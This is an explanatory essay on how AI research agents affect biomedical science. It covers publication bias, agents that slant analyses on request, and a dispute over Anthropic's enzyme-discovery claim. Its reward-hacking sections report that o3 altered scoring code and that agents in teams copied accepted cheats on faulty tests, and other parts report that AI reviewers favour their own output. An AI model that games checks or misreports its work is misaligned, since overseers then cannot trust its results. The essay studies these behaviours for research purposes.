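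Publication bias affects an agent twice. A language model learns to predict text, and a typical paper that states a hypothesis goes on to report that it was right. The model therefore learns the success rate of published hypotheses, which is much higher than the rate for all tested hypotheses. When the agent later searches the literature for evidence, it finds the same one-sided collection of papers. Even an agent that read every published antidepressant paper correctly could overestimate how well the drugs work.

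Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) found a pattern that fits this explanation when they repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of the human participants. When the original experiment had found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one between 68% and 83% of the time. However, simulated participants tend to answer more alike than real people do, which can make even a trivial difference significant, so the study doesn't isolate the influence of the literature.

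Models also rarely propose null hypotheses, which predict that there is no effect. Biased training data could explain this, but so could the requests models get, since scientists looking for a drug target seldom ask which proteins are irrelevant. The training data also includes failed replications, trial registries and essays about publication bias, so language models can describe the problem accurately when asked, but an agent may not use that knowledge when it estimates its own chances of success.

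### Two agents and one health survey

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how easily a request can shape a result. They gave two agents the same data from the 2017–2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which covers a sample of the US population. The data include each person's blood vitamin D level and a depression symptom score from 0 to 27. They told Agent A to produce an analysis consistent with the idea that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and Agent B to produce one that found no link. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, with instructions not to make up results and to record every choice they made.

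| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Result requested | More vitamin D, fewer symptoms | No link |
| Survey weights, which make the sample represent the population | Use them | Leave them out of the main analysis |
| Main factors to adjust for | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass index and season | Age and sex, with ethnicity optional |
| People to include | Adults with both measurements | A narrower group, such as adults with complete records or higher incomes |
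| Change in symptom score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Each agent got the result it was asked for. Agent A's result was highly significant (p = 0.0006), and Agent B's was not significant (p = 0.855). Each agent had instructions to try another defensible version if an analysis did not give the desired result. Agent B's report also had to include a paragraph explaining why its approach was plausible.

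The two results conflict less than their conclusions, "linked" and "not linked", suggest. Fa and Culjak report Agent A's estimate per 10 units of vitamin D and Agent B's per single unit. When both are in the same units, as in the table, Agent B's interval includes Agent A's estimate. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect a link as small as the one Agent A found, so it is weak evidence against a link.

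It was a small demonstration, with one dataset, one underlying model and one reported result from each agent. The instructions also specified much of each analysis, and even told Agent B to omit the survey weights. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will carry out and defend a slanted analysis on request, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would slant one without such detailed instructions.

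Neither result is much use to a patient. By Agent A's estimate, people with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D, a large difference, score about 0.2 points lower on the 27-point scale. They may also spend more time outdoors or be healthier to begin with. *Effect of Long-term Vitamin D3 Supplementation vs Placebo on Risk of Depression* (Okereke and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the supplement itself in 18,353 adults aged 50 or older. After about five years, depression was almost equally common in the vitamin D and placebo groups. As with beta-carotene, more analysis of the survey could not have replaced the trial.

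Fa and Culjak contrast reanalysing a fixed dataset with programming. When an agent writes software, each failed test rules out a wrong program, so more attempts bring it closer to one that works. Each new analysis of the same data instead adds another explanation that fits the data and another chance of a false positive, and an agent can run hundreds in an afternoon. Fa and Culjak want researchers to publish claims from such analyses together with serious attempts to refute them.

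### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also exploit the check meant to assess their work, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. For example, it might alter the code that measured its score instead of solving the problem.

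Many research systems now use teams of agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

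In one experiment, teams of AI agents shared a record of their members' submissions, each labeled with whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, while agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid traced this difference mostly to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

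An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work still cheated. Agents seem to treat the accepted label partly as permission, because they copied the same code more often when it carried that label. But the code also showed them how to pass a test that honest work can't pass, which may explain why rejection didn't stop the copying. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the check had accepted a cheat, but once the check had accepted one, 82% still cheated after the warning.

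Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it's unclear which company's models are more honest. Evidence on whether the cheating persists is also mixed. When agents moved on to another problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule there too, compared with 32% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

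All the tasks were programming problems, so applying the results to biomedicine requires some guesswork. The nearest equivalent would be a team of agents searching for drug targets in data that contain no real effect, while an automated check accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. An honest agent that ran a single planned analysis would fail that check about 95% of the time, almost as reliably as correct programs failed the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. If one agent passed by trying many analyses and reporting only one, the shared record would show its method as a success, and the other agents could read it there.

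### Anthropic's enzyme announcement

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic introduced its new biology laboratory together with a finding. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's AI model Claude "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Its DNA contains evenly spaced repeats, and the new system has a similar layout.

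Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's team gave Claude one assignment, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). Claude agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases from a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

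An agent made the finding during a side investigation, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats and checked whether they matched any known system and whether anyone had published a description of them. The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the previously identified enzyme, a partner gene beside it and a row of 3 to 21 repeats.

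Human scientists did all the laboratory work and contributed more to the analysis than the word "autonomously" suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's own accounts. The announcement limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory work, but the technical report describes a second phase, after the search, in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", which fits the technical report better than it fits the announcement.

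The experiments showed that the repeats are active in some way. Constantin reports that cells read the array out as a set of distinct short RNAs, and that in published data from one virus these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team had not shown that the enzyme works or that it acts on these RNAs. Nobody knew what the system does for the virus or whether it could edit genes. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know the function, and the press repeated this, including in Constantin's headline and the summary at the top of *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). The company did not overclaim on this point, although comparing the system to CRISPR invited readers to imagine a use that no experiment supported.

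### Who found the repeats first?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told the New York Times that he first found them in 2022, in unusually large viruses, and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The group had not published its work, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. According to Bot Mutiny, Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

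Anthropic denied this, saying that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. Mestre did not accuse the company of taking his work on purpose. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN he couldn't demonstrate that it had, and thought it more plausible that the search drew on a good deal of existing knowledge and human direction. But he stopped using Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

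Both sides could be right, since Mestre's group may have seen the repeats first and Anthropic's may have been the first to describe them publicly. Two groups searching public DNA databases can find the same pattern independently, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a leak. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. If so, independent discovery is even more likely, but the finding is also less new.

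Outsiders can't check either account properly. They would need Mestre's dated notes to compare the findings, and Anthropic's training records to test its denial. The agent's written reasoning describes how it noticed the repeats, but a hint absorbed in training could influence where a model looks without appearing in that reasoning. A more informative test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first shared its data. If that model also found ART, Anthropic's account would be much stronger. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence against the account, since an older model might be less capable.

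The dispute also shows a limit to any agent's claim of novelty. The agent searched the literature before reporting the pattern, as a careful scientist would, but that search couldn't find a Copenhagen group's unpublished work. Anthropic could support the claim "We found no published description," but whether the pattern was "novel" depended on what other people knew.

### What counts as a discovery?

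Many biologists had objections besides priority. *Media Monitor* reports on a widely shared post, later endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. MIT Technology Review agreed that the agents had helped with routine work but not that they had made a discovery. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted by Recul, said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Four of the six people who signed the technical report were senior molecular biologists.

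Anthropic's defenders can answer that scientific discoveries have often begun with an odd pattern. Scientists first noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and the observation mattered even though they took another 20 years to show what the repeats do. Choosing which of 200,000 enzyme clusters deserve attention also takes judgement. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considered this a real change, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and decided for itself what was interesting. He added that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and turning it into useful knowledge. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a CRISPR pioneer, read the report and found the result "genuinely intriguing".

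CRISPR is a flattering comparison, however, because it is famous for proving useful, and nobody keeps a list of the strange repeats that led nowhere. Judging the odds for ART would require knowing how often patterns like it have turned out to matter. Constantin relays one reason for optimism from Anthropic, which is that the few known systems with the same set of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA.

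It is fair to call the repeats a discovery in the modest sense that nobody had published them. The evidence does not yet support calling ART a working enzyme system, because the enzyme may not be active. "Autonomously" is accurate for the 21.5-hour search but not for the whole project. There was therefore some overclaiming, mostly about Claude's role and the novelty of the finding, and less about the biology.

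### Which of these pressures are new?

Academic scientists also benefit from striking results. They compete for grants, jobs and credit for being first, and their universities advertise the findings. Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases from leading UK universities in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. A third of the releases made stronger claims about causes than the papers did, and 36% of those about animal studies exaggerated what the results meant for people. Anthropic's announcement was not unusual compared with these releases.

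Drug companies have more money at stake. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. The makers of the heart-rhythm drugs also helped persuade experts that counting extra beats was a good enough way to judge the drugs. But a company that believes its own exaggeration can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a failed Phase III trial, so companies have a strong reason to find out privately whether a drug works.

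An AI company has less of that discipline when it announces a finding from basic biology. The company sells the model, and the finding advertises what the model can do, even if the finding later proves wrong. The advertisement is most effective if the model seems to have done most of the work, so the company gains by playing down what its scientists contributed. Academics usually have the opposite incentive, because they win grants for their own contributions, not their software's. But an AI company that develops its own drugs would face the same costly trials as any other drug company.

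Anthropic can still be careful. A few weeks before the enzyme announcement, it published the failures of its protein designs along with the successes. A binding test gives a clear count of failures, which makes them easier to report, but a search that produces one interesting pattern and 18 other reports has no comparable score.

The Copenhagen dispute involves another new pressure. Scientists have always worried that a rival might see their unpublished work while reviewing it, but reviewers see one paper or grant application at a time. Thousands of groups now type unpublished results into software made by companies that do their own research. Even if those companies never look at the data, scientists who fear that they do may share less, or publish too soon to protect their claim.

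A dishonest or careless scientist could always try many analyses and report the best one, but each took hours or days of work. Agents remove most of that work, which makes the practice possible on a larger scale. Copies of one model are also likely to have the same blind spots, so agreement among 949 sessions is much weaker evidence than agreement among even a few independent laboratories.

Agents are in one respect easier to correct than scientists, because they have no careers to protect and their developers can change their training and instructions. The gap between guessing rates of 4% and 59%, and the fact that one model in Vaid's experiments never cheated, suggest that such changes can make a large difference. But developers can train a model out of overclaiming only where someone can detect it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people became worse at detecting wrong answers as the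 models became more persuasive, even though they were judging stories and short programs, which are much easier to check than a new cause of disease.

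## Can scientists judge AI hypotheses by reading them?

Unlike the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, scientists who read an agent's hypotheses know the subject and can take more than a few minutes. The largest study of how such experts rate AI hypotheses, from the University of Chicago, measured their opinions, so evidence of how much expert readers miss has to come from other experiments.

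### What 5,259 scientists thought

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, started with 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. About 88% were in biology or medicine. A language model wrote down the puzzle each paper addressed and the relevant background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. The team then asked 26 models to propose answers to these puzzles. Each paper's author received five of the answers, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated each from 1 to 9 on how novel it was, how feasible to test, how likely to be true and how willing they would be to adopt it.

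The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part. The team used 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them, under 5% of those invited. These scientists resembled the other invitees in age, publications, citations and past use of AI, but scientists who are curious about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

On average, the hypotheses got middling ratings. Scientists were most willing to adopt the ones they thought were probably true. Each extra point in the probability rating raised willingness by about 0.3 points, compared with just over 0.1 for feasibility or novelty. Probability mattered more in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments cost more there. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality about the same as others did.

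Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the probability ratings are opinions. Cardiologists surveyed in 1985 would probably have given high ratings to the idea that suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives, which turned out to be wrong. The survey also covered only AI hypotheses, so it can't show whether human ones would have been rated higher. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may produce better hypotheses.

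### A preference for familiar ideas

Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured this with software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. When the score was 0.1 higher, scientists rated a hypothesis about a third of a point more likely to be true and a third of a point less novel. They were also more willing to adopt it than expected from its quality ratings alone.

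Some of this preference is reasonable. The authors had usually just published data on their own hypothesis, so a similar one may have had more evidence behind it. The survey can't separate good judgement from attachment to one's own ideas, because nobody knows which hypotheses are true. But a laboratory that keeps whichever agent its scientists rate highest may end up with one that repeats what they already believe. Gastroenterologists in 1983 would probably have given a low rating to the bacterial theory of ulcers, which was later confirmed.

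Most drugs don't work for any given disease, so the right hypothesis is often that a drug has no effect. Human authors seldom propose such null hypotheses, and all 26 models did so even less often, including two that could search the web. A scientist who reads five explanations of how drug X reduces liver scarring may pick the best and forget to ask whether the drug reduces scarring at all.

Bao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that reported no null findings had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing is consistent with AI influence, though other changes in publishing could also explain the rise.

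### Can AI judges predict what experts think?

An AI system that predicted expert ratings could screen thousands of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the experts. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' on any question, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A correlation of 0.35 means the model's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in the experts'. The models also scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the rating scale, which is little help in choosing among them.

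Robin and Co-Scientist avoid that last problem by comparing hypotheses two at a time. When Bao and colleagues asked the three models which of two hypotheses was better, the models agreed with the expert 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question also changed their answers. A tournament can average out some of that inconsistency over many comparisons, but not a preference that affects every comparison.

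The researchers got better results by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the experts' ratings. On pairs of biology hypotheses it had not seen, the model agreed with the expert 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. For comparison, in reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, when one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. This is only a rough benchmark, because most of the conferences were in computer science and the reviewers judged whole papers. But it suggests that a single expert is unreliable at picking the better of two ideas.

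The trained model makes expert opinion cheap, but it also copies any mistake the experts share.

### Errors planted in medical papers

To measure how much expert readers miss, researchers have planted errors in medical papers and counted how many reviewers found. In the largest such experiment, Schroter and colleagues (2008) altered three reports of randomised trials so that each contained nine major and five minor errors. They asked 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 major errors per paper, *Keep calm and carry on* reports. They most often noticed that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper spotted this, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

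An earlier experiment had a similar result. Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

The experiments show what ordinary expert reading achieves, but more readers would catch more errors. If each reader independently had a 30% chance of noticing each error, three readers together would find about 66% of them and ten would find 97%. In practice the gain is smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. These reviewers were also unpaid, and reviewers for a company about to spend millions on a drug would read more carefully.

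*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reviews. But in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and a checklist tool detected missing information in trial reports more accurately than journals' usual review process did. A scientist reading an agent's report may therefore do better with a list of specific things to check than with a request to judge its quality.

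### When researchers carried out the ideas

Even careful readers may overrate an idea because its problems appear only when someone tries it. Si and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In their first study, more than 100 researchers in the field wrote or reviewed research ideas. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, without knowing which were which.

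In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or an AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas were the AI's. Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, which eliminated the AI's earlier advantage. On many measures the human ideas now scored higher, although with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance.

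The reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked and what the experiments had left out, so their scores, though still opinions, were better informed. The Chicago ratings are like the scores from Si and colleagues' first study, because the raters had read a proposal but seen no results. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment in biomedicine, where carrying out 43 ideas would cost far more than in computing. Biomedical ideas could lose at least as much appeal when tested, since cells and patients are less predictable than software, but that is a guess.

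### Supervising agents in a fruit fly laboratory

An agent that analyses data also leaves a record of what it did, so a scientist can read more than the final report. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team's experience shows what a scientist can learn by auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it during a run, or steering it with instructions beforehand.

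In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. Its final numbers were close enough to the right answer that the researchers counted the run as a success. They did not discover until they reviewed its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but using another fly could have given a wrong answer.

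Audits like this take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages total 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read. If each of the 949 sessions in Anthropic's enzyme search left a record that long, one person would need about 12 working weeks to read them all. Asking the agent to summarize its reasoning is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong. Outsiders also often don't have the records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83% came with published code but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

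Monitoring during a run could catch an error before the agent builds on it. The fly team's lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a plot that would help. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on the plot don't, the agent has probably used the wrong data. A biologist can see this in seconds. But the plot can look fine when every label is off by one frame, which can happen if an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The researchers didn't watch their agents continuously, and someone who tried would have to keep up as the agent changed its plan.

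Steering an agent requires the scientist to anticipate its mistakes. The team debated whether to give agents only a goal and the data, or to add the intermediate steps and some ready-made code. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the shorter instructions. But writing out every step takes time the agent was supposed to save and works only if the scientist already knows the right method. Detailed instructions can also push an agent towards a conclusion, as happened in Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment.

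Passi and Singh's examples come from one team, so they show how errors can escape supervision but not how often they do.

### What AI reviewers add

AI reviewers can read every line of a long record, which people rarely have time to do. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on some of the work such a review would involve, using 203 tasks built from real life-science data. Some tasks had a defect planted in the data, such as contamination, some had sound data, and others contained traps in the analysis. In one of these traps, a program's default setting suited narrow regions of DNA, but the chemical mark under study covers broad ones. The program ran without an error message and produced results that looked complete but underestimated how much DNA carried the mark.

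The models earned a perfect score in 61% of the evaluations that involved checking data and 34% of those that involved checking an analysis. They were poor at recognising sound data, accepting it in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of eight sound datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five.

False alarms on that scale would waste much of a scientist's time. Suppose 20 of 100 datasets have a defect, and an AI reviewer flags all 20 but also flags 70% of the sound ones. The scientist then has to investigate 76 warnings, only about a quarter of which are real. The true rate of false alarms is uncertain because there were only eight sound datasets per model, but a laboratory should measure it before relying on an AI reviewer's warnings.

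The models also did not always fully account for problems they had found. In 425 evaluations they fully recognised a problem with the analysis, but in 126 of these they earned only half credit for reflecting it in their conclusions. So an agent might mention contaminated samples in one paragraph of its report and state its conclusion with full confidence in another. A human reader can catch this by comparing the stated limitations with the conclusion, without redoing the analysis.

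AI reviewers may also favour AI work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. In a study of 20 models described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

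Neither study was about biomedicine, but both give laboratories a reason not to let a model judge its own hypotheses. Using a model from another company as the judge removes the most direct conflict of interest. But it may not add a very different perspective, because Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company produced more similar ideas than models from different companies.

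An AI reviewer's specific criticisms are probably more useful than its scores. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, studied 103 computing papers written by an automated system and scored by an AI reviewer. About three-quarters of the scores fell between 5 and 6, so they were little help in deciding which papers deserved attention. In its written reviews, the AI reviewer identified particular faults, such as weak comparisons, missing earlier work and limited statistical analysis. Scientists can't check a score of 5.4 by itself, but they can often confirm or dismiss a criticism like "this cited study was in mice, not patients" in a minute.

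### Which errors can reading catch?

Whether a reader can find an error depends mostly on what they have in front of them.

| Error | What a checker needs to find it |
|---|---|
| The conclusion goes beyond the data, for example from mice to patients or from correlation to cause | The report |
| A cited paper doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | The cited papers |
| The agent used a wrong method, such as one fly for the whole group | The code and the record of the run |
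| The agent tried many analyses and reported the best | A record of every analysis |
| The original measurements are faulty or made up | Laboratory records, and often a repeat of the experiment |
| The hypothesis fits all the available evidence but is false | New data |

Someone who reads only the report can reliably check for only the first of these errors. Checking citations and methods takes more work, but a patient expert with the right files can do both, and an AI reviewer can suggest where to look. Statistical checks can help detect hidden analyses and suspicious data.

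A false hypothesis can fit all the evidence, as the beta-carotene hypothesis did, so a reader's approval is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 hypotheses are true, and a reader rejects 30% of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of the 73 that remain, 14% are true, up from 10%. Rejecting 70% of the false ones would raise the share only to 27%. Both percentages are too high for real readers, who also reject some true hypotheses, especially unfamiliar ones. Reading can still save a laboratory from paying to test dozens of bad ideas, but most of the hypotheses that pass will be false.

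## Which checks can be made without a new experiment?

Scientists can test an agent's hypothesis further without a laboratory by reanalysing existing data. This takes hours instead of months and can catch errors that a careful reader of the report would miss. A good example is an outside audit of Kosmos, the agent whose interpretations were less accurate than its calculations.

### Three hypotheses about radiation

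In *When AI Does Science* (2025), Nusrat and Nusrat used public data to rebuild the analyses behind three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer. They also built a null model for each hypothesis from random genes. If random genes do as well as the ones Kosmos named, the result gives no reason to think that Kosmos's genes are special.

The first hypothesis concerned p53, a protein that switches on protective genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos claimed that the activity of certain damage-response genes before irradiation predicts how strong the p53 response is. The auditors averaged the activity of the five genes Kosmos had named and compared the result with the rise in activity of nine p53 target genes six hours after irradiation. They then repeated the comparison with 10,000 random sets of five genes.

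In the second hypothesis, Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation predicts how breast cancer cells respond. OGT would predict how strongly radiation turns down one group of genes, and CDO1 how strongly it turns up another. The auditors compared each of the two with 10,000 individual genes chosen at random.

The third was a 12-gene signature, a score that averages the activity of 12 genes in a patient's tumour. Kosmos proposed that it predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. The auditors compared it with 5,000 random 12-gene signatures.

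| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five damage-response genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts how far genes turn down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how far genes turn up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
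| 12-gene signature predicts the cancer's return | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.66% | Uncertain |
| | | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% | |

"Refuted" is too strong for the p53 claim. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those rankings, or 75%, give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. The auditors found almost exactly the same share with random genes. Even a perfect correlation would have had a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so these data could not have produced a significant result. Kosmos had no basis for presenting the link as a finding, but the link may still exist.

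The CDO1 result is the strongest of the four, but the auditors tested it on the same data that Kosmos used to find it. If the dataset covers about 20,000 genes, roughly 80 of them (0.39%) do as well as CDO1. An agent that searched all 20,000 and named one of the best would find an apparent outlier even in noise. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that Kosmos also drew on the literature about metabolism, which would make CDO1 less likely to be a chance finding. A second set of irradiated breast cancer cells would provide a much better test.

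Whether the prostate signature outperforms random signatures depends on the measure. The concordance index is the share of patient pairs in which the one with the higher score relapses sooner, so guessing would give 0.5. Fewer than 2% of random signatures matched Kosmos's on this measure, but 37% matched its hazard ratio, which is how much the risk of relapse rises when the score goes up by one unit. The concordance index is the fairer comparison because a signature that predicts poorly can still have a large hazard ratio if its score barely varies between patients, which makes one unit a very large difference.

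### Why random signatures are a harder test

The ordinary p-value for the prostate signature was 0.007. This is how often a result at least this strong would occur if the genes had no connection with the cancer's return. But in some cancers almost any group of genes has a connection, because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and thousands of genes become more or less active when cells divide. Ruling out "no connection" is then easy and gives little information about the 12 genes in particular.

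Comparison with random signatures works as follows:

1. Score every patient with the proposed signature and measure how well the score predicts the outcome.
2. Pick the same number of genes at random from the same dataset, and repeat the measurement on the same patients.
3. Do this thousands of times.
4. Count the share of random signatures that predict the outcome at least as well as the proposed one.

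That share replaces the ordinary p-value. Tumour growth and quirks in how the laboratory processed the samples also affect the random signatures, so the proposed signature stands out only if it predicts better than the random ones do.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested signatures on data from 295 patients. Two signatures that have nothing to do with cancer, one for the effect of laughing after a meal and one for the effect of bullying on the brains of mice, were significantly associated with survival. So were 77% of the random signatures they generated in a wide range of sizes (p < 0.05). Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random signatures of the same size, and 11 did worse than the typical random signature.

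Venet and colleagues traced most of this to cell division, which they measured with 131 genes that are active when cells multiply. After they adjusted for that measure, the published and random signatures lost nearly all their power to predict survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not solve the problem, because more than half of the genes they measured varied with tumour growth.

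Testing a second group of patients would not have exposed the error. Venet and colleagues did this, and the signatures ranked in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the two sets of hazard ratios. Tumour growth is related to outcome in both groups, so the second test repeated the error, just as a second laboratory would if it used the same faulty dye.

The comparison with random signatures has critics and limits. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, a 2019 article in BMC Medical Genomics, calculates it differently and finds that the published signatures look more significant than their ordinary p-values suggest, so the result depends on the choice of null model. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that random genes are also an imperfect comparison, because genes that work together vary together and random ones mostly don't. A signature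 that only tracks tumour growth can still help a doctor predict who will relapse, but it doesn't identify a cause, which a company looking for a drug target needs.

### POPPER and e-values

Nusrat and Nusrat designed each null model by hand, which would be slow for thousands of hypotheses. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called POPPER that automates much of the work. Given a claim such as "gene A regulates protein B", one agent proposes a measurable consequence, for example that the two are active in the same tissues. A language model then judges whether the test is relevant. If it is, another agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value. The system keeps proposing tests until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit.

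Testing repeatedly and stopping at a good result normally produces too many false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, so the chance of turning one dollar into 20 or more is at most one in 20. The gambler can stake the whole payout on the next test, which multiplies the e-values, and can stop at any time without changing that limit.

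Huang and colleagues use this conversion, where κ is a number between 0 and 1:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

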